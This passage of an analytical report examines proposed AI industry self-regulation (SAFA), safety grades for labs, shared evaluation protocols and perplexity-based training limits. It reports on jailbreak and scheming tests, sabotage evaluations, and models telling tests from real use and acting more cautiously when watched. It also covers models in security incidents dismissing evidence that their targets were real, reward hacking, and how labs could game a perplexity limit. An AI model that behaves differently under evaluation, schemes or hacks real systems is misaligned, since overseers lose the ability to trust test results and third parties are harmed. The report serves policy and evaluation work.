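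The researchers blame this partly on the design of the commitments. The wording was often vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor the companies' actions or report them to the public. The researchers recommend commitments that are tailored to individual companies and that outsiders can verify. The White House accord of September 2026 adds outside auditors but lets companies keep the auditors' findings private.

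For its broader July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, including companies' tests, safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and records on current harms. Its reviewers graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
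| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The index only partly measures whether companies keep their promises. Companies get credit on some indicators for signing a commitment, and on one for answering the institute's own survey. Reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked, so a different panel might well change the exact scores, though it would have to disagree with this one a great deal to put Mistral above Anthropic.

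SAFA's three founders took the top three places in the institute's ranking. SAFA would thus differ from Responsible Care, which attracted the dirtier companies. But the labs most in need of common rules might be the last to accept them. A high ranking also did not guarantee safety. All four of the highest-scoring companies were involved in the summer's security incidents, which the public learned of only after the institute had finished collecting evidence.

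### Which conditions went with success

The table compares the four precedents with SAFA as the press described it in September.

| | Who must join | Who approves the rules | Who inspects | What a breach costs | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly all brokerage firms, by law | The SEC | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Many penalties, but unclear how much misconduct they prevent |
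| INPO | Nobody by law, but every nuclear utility belongs | INPO, with the industry | INPO staff and people from other plants | A bad score, higher premiums or suspension, with the NRC behind it | Much safer plants, for several reasons |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members of the trade association | The association | Nobody from outside | Expulsion in theory | Members cut pollution no faster than others |
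| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | Its members | Nobody, under the 2023 plan | No penalty in the 2023 plan | Published research, but no measured effect on safety |
| SAFA, as reported | Nobody | Apparently its members | Certified auditors and perhaps SAFA | Undecided | None yet |

The two bodies with the stronger records both have inspectors from outside the company, members who would lose a lot by leaving, and a federal agency that can step in when the body's own pressure fails. In the 1990s, Responsible Care required no outside inspections and had never expelled a member for ignoring its codes. The government regulated chemical companies, but no federal agency enforced the program's codes. King reached a similar view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He says effective programs use pressure from outside the industry, often have third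 parties check compliance, and need a forum for changing the rules as circumstances change.

Having a regulator is not enough if it leaves the checking to the companies. In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary program that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. It ended the program in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and its chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed."

Four cases can't show which condition matters most, because the successful bodies met all the conditions at once. Only Responsible Care has a proper comparison between members and non-members, so there is better evidence that weak self-regulation fails than that strong self-regulation succeeds.

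INPO probably also benefited from the lack of competition between utilities. When it began, most utilities had a local monopoly and little reason to hide a good safety idea from a utility in another state. AI labs compete for the same customers, and an inspector borrowed from OpenAI would learn things at Anthropic that could help OpenAI compete. SAFA would therefore need more permanent staff than INPO has, or strict limits on what borrowed experts could see.

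SAFA would look most like Responsible Care after 2005 because of its certified auditors. It could become more like INPO by asking insurers and large customers to require membership, and by agreeing to report serious violations to CAISI. But CAISI could not order a lab to stop, so SAFA would still lack the backing of a regulator like the one that closed Peach Bottom.

SAFA could also help outsiders judge whether it works by publishing its members' incidents and audit results. King and Lenox could do their study only because a federal law required all chemical plants, members or not, to publish their emissions in a standard form. If SAFA keeps its records secret, outsiders won't be able to do a similar study of AI labs. A fair comparison would also need the same records from labs that refuse to join, which only a government could require.

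## Whether common tests can show that a model is safe

Inspectors usually assess an AI lab by how its models perform on tests. If SAFA persuaded two labs to test their models in the same way, outsiders could compare the results. But a model can pass every test in a careful protocol and still cause serious harm after release.

### What the labs would have to agree on

Labs' scores are comparable only if the test conditions match, so a common protocol would have to fix at least seven settings.

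| Setting | What could go wrong without a rule |
|---|---|
| Model version | A lab tests a model in March, trains it further and releases it in May |
| Safeguards | One lab leaves its filters on and measures the finished product, while the other turns them off and measures the underlying ability |
| Tools | One model can search the web and run code, while the other has to work from memory |
| Attempts | One model gets a single try at each task, while the other gets a hundred |
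| Computing budget | One model has to stop after ten minutes, while the other can work for two days |
| Scoring | One lab gives credit for partial success and the other doesn't |
| Pass mark | Both models get the same score, but only one lab treats it as dangerous |

Some of these settings have no single correct value. Testing without safeguards is realistic for an open-weight model, because users can remove them. For a model available only through the developer's servers, testers would want results both with and without safeguards, to see how well the safeguards work and what the model could do if they failed.

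It is hard to agree on a pass mark. In one kind of biological weapons test that the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with a model's help and some without, and testers measure how much the model improves the success rate.

Suppose that 4 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 8% to 20%, an increase of 12 percentage points, to 2.5 times the original rate. A standard that allowed a rise of up to 15 points would pass this model, but one that allowed the rate to double at most would fail it. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the protocol would need to set the number of participants.

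### How the number of attempts changes the result

A hypothetical standard uses a test with 20 hacking tasks. It counts a task as completed if the model succeeds at least once, and it requires stronger safeguards for any model that completes half the tasks. If a model has a 5% chance of completing each task on any one try, its chance of completing a given task within n independent tries is 1 − 0.95^n.

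| Attempts per task | Chance of completing a task | Tasks completed, on average | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 of 20 | No |
| 10 | 40% | 8 of 20 | No |
| 20 | 64% | 13 of 20 | Yes |
| 100 | 99% | 20 of 20 | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. A lab that wanted to avoid the safeguards could argue for ten attempts, which is a plausible number.

How many attempts a test should allow depends on the danger. A criminal can ask a model to write malware as many times as it takes, so a test of that ability should allow many. Someone attacking a well-guarded network may get only one or two tries before the defenders notice. SAFA could avoid some of the argument over the number by requiring labs to publish success rates for several attempt limits, which would show how quickly a model's success rate rises with more attempts.

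### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried something like a common test before. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results that August. Those models are long out of date, so the exercise now matters mainly for what it showed about the testing method.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards so that these would not interfere with the tests. OpenAI's main results were:

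| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Simulated users try to trick the model into revealing it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training) | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | o3 and o4-mini did slightly better than the Claude models |
| Answering factual questions | No web access | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more errors |
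| Scheming, such as breaking a promise and lying about it | 13 tasks, with 100 runs of each | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall, with almost no difference between the companies |

#### Problems with scoring

OpenAI used an automated grader for the jailbreak test. Its staff checked a large sample of the errors by hand and concluded that the grader's mistakes explained most of the small gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and Anthropic's. In one case, a simulated landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away families and disabled people. The grader marked Sonnet 4's outright refusal as a success and Opus 4's reply, which steered the landlord toward lawful criteria such as credit history, as a failure.

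The factual questions raised a different problem, because a refusal can count as either caution or unhelpfulness. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and answers the other 30, getting 15 right and 15 wrong, while a second model answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. A test could reasonably count wrong answers, which favors the first model, or right answers, which favors the second, or the share of answers that are right, on which they tie.

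#### Different products, different settings

In another test, the models had to tutor students in mathematics without giving away the answers. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of instructions from companies that build products with them. With that layer, o3's score rose above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the layer out of the comparison.

That made the test fairer but less realistic, since a company selling a tutoring product would presumably use every available control. SAFA would face the same trade-off whenever one lab's product has a safeguard that another's lacks. It could require two results, one under identical conditions and one with each developer's recommended settings.

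OpenAI was not aiming for exact comparisons, partly because it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's. Almost all the scheming tasks had been developed by trying to make OpenAI's smaller reasoning models misbehave, which could make the tasks harder for OpenAI's models than for Claude. The tests also deliberately put models under stress, so the failure rates do not estimate how often the models misbehaved in ordinary use.

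#### Anthropic's tests and what came later

Anthropic focused on difficult, high-stakes simulated situations, often with long conversations. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic thought such tests could catch behavior that ordinary pre-release testing was likely to miss. OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than Claude, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic designed the tests to favor its own models. OpenAI accepted that Anthropic had found room for improvement in how OpenAI's models handled requests for harmful help and how readily they flattered users.

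The exchange also included tests that OpenAI had not emphasized, such as one on whistleblowing. Anthropic argued that no single team could think of every useful test. This is a good reason for labs to share methods, whatever they decide about common pass marks.

OpenAI later worked with Apollo Research, a safety testing group, to test whether models deliberately withhold or distort information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports such behavior in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rates the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models acting on their own as very low but "not fully negligible." Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside the report.

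British government testers studied whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research when used as research assistants in a simulated AI lab (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). The testers could read the Claude models' full written reasoning but not GPT-5's. Even one tester using one method may therefore have better evidence about one company's models than another's, unless a standard also specifies what access each lab must give.

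### What a clean record can hide

Tests are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If a model fails with probability p on each use, its chance of passing all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 1%. A popular model can reach a million uses very quickly, and a rate close to 1% would mean about 10,000 failures in that many uses.

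Dividing three by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

If each trial cost $10, the test in the last row would cost $30 million, and a lab would have to repeat it for every new model and every kind of failure. OpenAI ran each scheming task 100 times, which corresponds to the first row, so a model that never schemed in those runs could still scheme on that task up to about 3% of the time.

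The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. OpenAI's jailbreak test had about 1,200 prompts, but they were variations on only 60 questions. A model that refuses to explain how to launder money in English will probably also refuse in French. A perfect record would put the failure rate below 0.25% if the 1,200 prompts were fully independent, but only below about 5% if the variations added no information, because the test would then amount to 60 trials. The actual limit is somewhere in between, so a common standard should count the different situations tested as well as the total runs.

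A failure that is rare in testing can become common once attackers find it. A jailbreak that works on one prompt in a million is harmless if people come across it only by accident, but a criminal who finds that prompt can reuse it and publish it. Random trials can't measure this danger well, so testers also need specialists who look for weaknesses.

### How quickly tests go out of date

The UK AI Security Institute tests hacking ability in simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. *How good is Mythos?* recounts that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of a range called "The Last Ones," succeeding in at least one of ten attempts. Anthropic's documentation for the model estimated that a similar attack would take an expert more than 10 hours. The network was small and weakly defended.

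On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both of these OpenAI models had compromised the network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The result shows how far models had advanced in eight months, but it doesn't show that they could break into any well-defended company, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

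The hardest range can no longer distinguish between the best models. If Google released a model twice as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, both would score close to 100%. A standard based on the range could still identify models that need strong safeguards, but it could not measure how much better the next model is at hacking.

Written tests become less useful in the same way. When MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have largely stopped reporting the results.

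Revising the tests every three months, as Hassabis suggested, would help, but people could no longer tell directly whether a higher score meant a more capable model or an easier test. SAFA could keep some old tasks in each new edition so that scores can be compared across editions. It would have to keep those tasks secret, because a model can learn the answers if they appear in its training data.

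### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may act more cautiously when tested. Testers would then overestimate its safety, and running more trials of the same kind would not correct the error.

Souly and colleagues examined both sabotage and whether models can recognize tests. They found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging the research. But when asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 could tell test scenarios from real use. This doesn't prove that either model behaved better because it recognized a test, but it makes a clean result less reassuring than it would be from a model that couldn't tell the difference.

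A model that mistakes the real world for an exercise may also be more reckless than its ordinary test results suggest. In Anthropic's security incidents, models dismissed evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

One partial remedy is to use more realistic material. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that prompts written for a test can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognizable as tests, and suggests also using real conversations. For example, a lab could give a new model the openings of thousands of real chats and examine its replies before releasing it. This would probably work better for a chatbot than for an agent, because a conversation is much easier to replay than a week's work inside a company's computer systems.

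### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a very different common measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

#### How to calculate it

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To measure perplexity, testers show the model text that it hasn't seen in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

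perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

1. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386.
2. Their average is −1.040.
3. Reversing the sign gives 1.040, and exp(1.040) is about 2.83.

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, 1.040 in this case, and call it log-perplexity or pretraining loss.

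#### What Pachocki proposed

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on internal code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Crossing that range would take about 11 months at the older rate of progress but only about seven weeks at the recent rate, which leaves little time to invent a new way of monitoring a model.

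According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman thought that discussing perplexity could help the signatories of the White House accord meet their commitments. Neither company appears to have proposed that SAFA run the measurements.

#### Why the labs' numbers don't match

Labs split text into tokens in different ways, which changes a model's perplexity. In the example, the four probabilities multiply to 1 in 64 for the whole passage. If another model gave the passage the same probability but split it into six tokens instead of four, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2. This lower perplexity would make it look better than the first model, although both predicted the passage equally well.

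This matters because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). An obvious correction is to measure uncertainty per character instead of per token. Each lab also tests on its own code, so the test text differs. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

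They are more worried that a lab could cheat by making its model look worse at prediction, and so stay within a limit. A crude way would be to have the model give the letter Z a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite on any text containing that letter, however capable it was. Auditors would notice this, but a lab might find a subtler way. Auditors would therefore need to inspect the training methods and data as well as the final number.

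#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own curve. He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The main limitation of perplexity is that it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for results such as correct answers or working code. OpenAI's older models show how much the second stage can add. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the scores below, which come from a capability index that Anthropic uses. A lower loss means better prediction.

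| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but scored 12 points below o3. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a lab can change the number by adjusting how it trains a model or formats the test. The third is that a limit would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This concern is reasonable because a model that learns from rewards can also learn to earn them in ways its developer didn't intend. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train their models, then apply all those improvements at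 once when the limit rose.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* bears on how much a limit would slow AI down. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

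If the same were true of the leading closed models, a strict limit on perplexity would cut the pace of progress by about half at most. The effect could be smaller, because labs that couldn't improve the first stage of training would put more effort into the second. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as part of a wider set of rules, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. That seems fair, because a flawed measure of progress can be useful as long as nobody relies on it alone.

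#### Why it can't measure safety

Perplexity measures a kind of capability. The more accurately a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity, whether the text is a poem, a tax return or a computer virus. Two labs could start with the same base model, and one could train it to refuse requests for malware while the other trained it to comply. The base model's perplexity would be the same for both labs, but the model trained to comply would be much more dangerous.

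Lower perplexity doesn't even guarantee higher accuracy, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on each of four questions, and each wrong answer a lower probability. It gets all four right and has a perplexity of 2.5. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on three questions but only 0.2 on the last, where it gives a wrong answer a higher probability. It gets that question wrong, but its perplexity is only about 1.6 because it gives the right answers to the other three such high probabilities.

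Under Pachocki's proposal, a lab would use perplexity to decide when to stop and evidence about monitoring to decide when it could safely continue. Labs would still need tests of behavior to decide when to continue, and Pachocki doesn't claim that low perplexity makes a model dangerous or that high perplexity makes it safe. Anthropic prefers to track several things, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

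### What common tests can still do

A bad result on a sound test is usually more informative than a good one. When a model breaks into a simulated network, the testers know that it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, they might only have given it too little time or the wrong tools. The UK institute thought its December results supported OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in OpenAI's highest category of hacking risk. SAFA's tests could also find models that need stronger safeguards, though they could never certify a model as harmless.

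Common tests can also reveal differences between models that are hard to see when each lab uses its own test. If three labs run the same 3,000 trials and one model gives dangerous help 90 times while the others do so twice each, that model's lab can't blame the difference on a harder test. The gap would be too large to be due to chance, and customers and journalists could understand it without knowing much statistics.

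A protocol can also set a minimum for how carefully labs work. It could require testers to confirm that a sealed network has no internet connection, keep complete logs and have people check a sample of the automated grades. The configuration errors behind several of the 2026 security incidents suggest that such basic rules would be worthwhile. These rules would also be easier to agree on than a pass mark, because they don't require the labs to decide how much risk is acceptable.

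Common rules can make a lab's claims easier to check. An outsider learns almost nothing from a statement that a model "passed extensive testing". If the report includes the exact version, the settings, the number of trials and every failure, another tester can repeat part of the work. Labs will object to publishing some of this, sometimes with good reason, since a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals.

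Commercial secrets are another obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the testers extensive access and let them share their main conclusions, but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had kept the right to tell readers that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

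The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit will come from more than one organization, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. SAFA could require a similar arrangement of its members and let a second evaluator see the evidence that the first could not publish. If both reached the same conclusion, the public would have more reason to believe it, and the lab would not have to reveal its methods to competitors.
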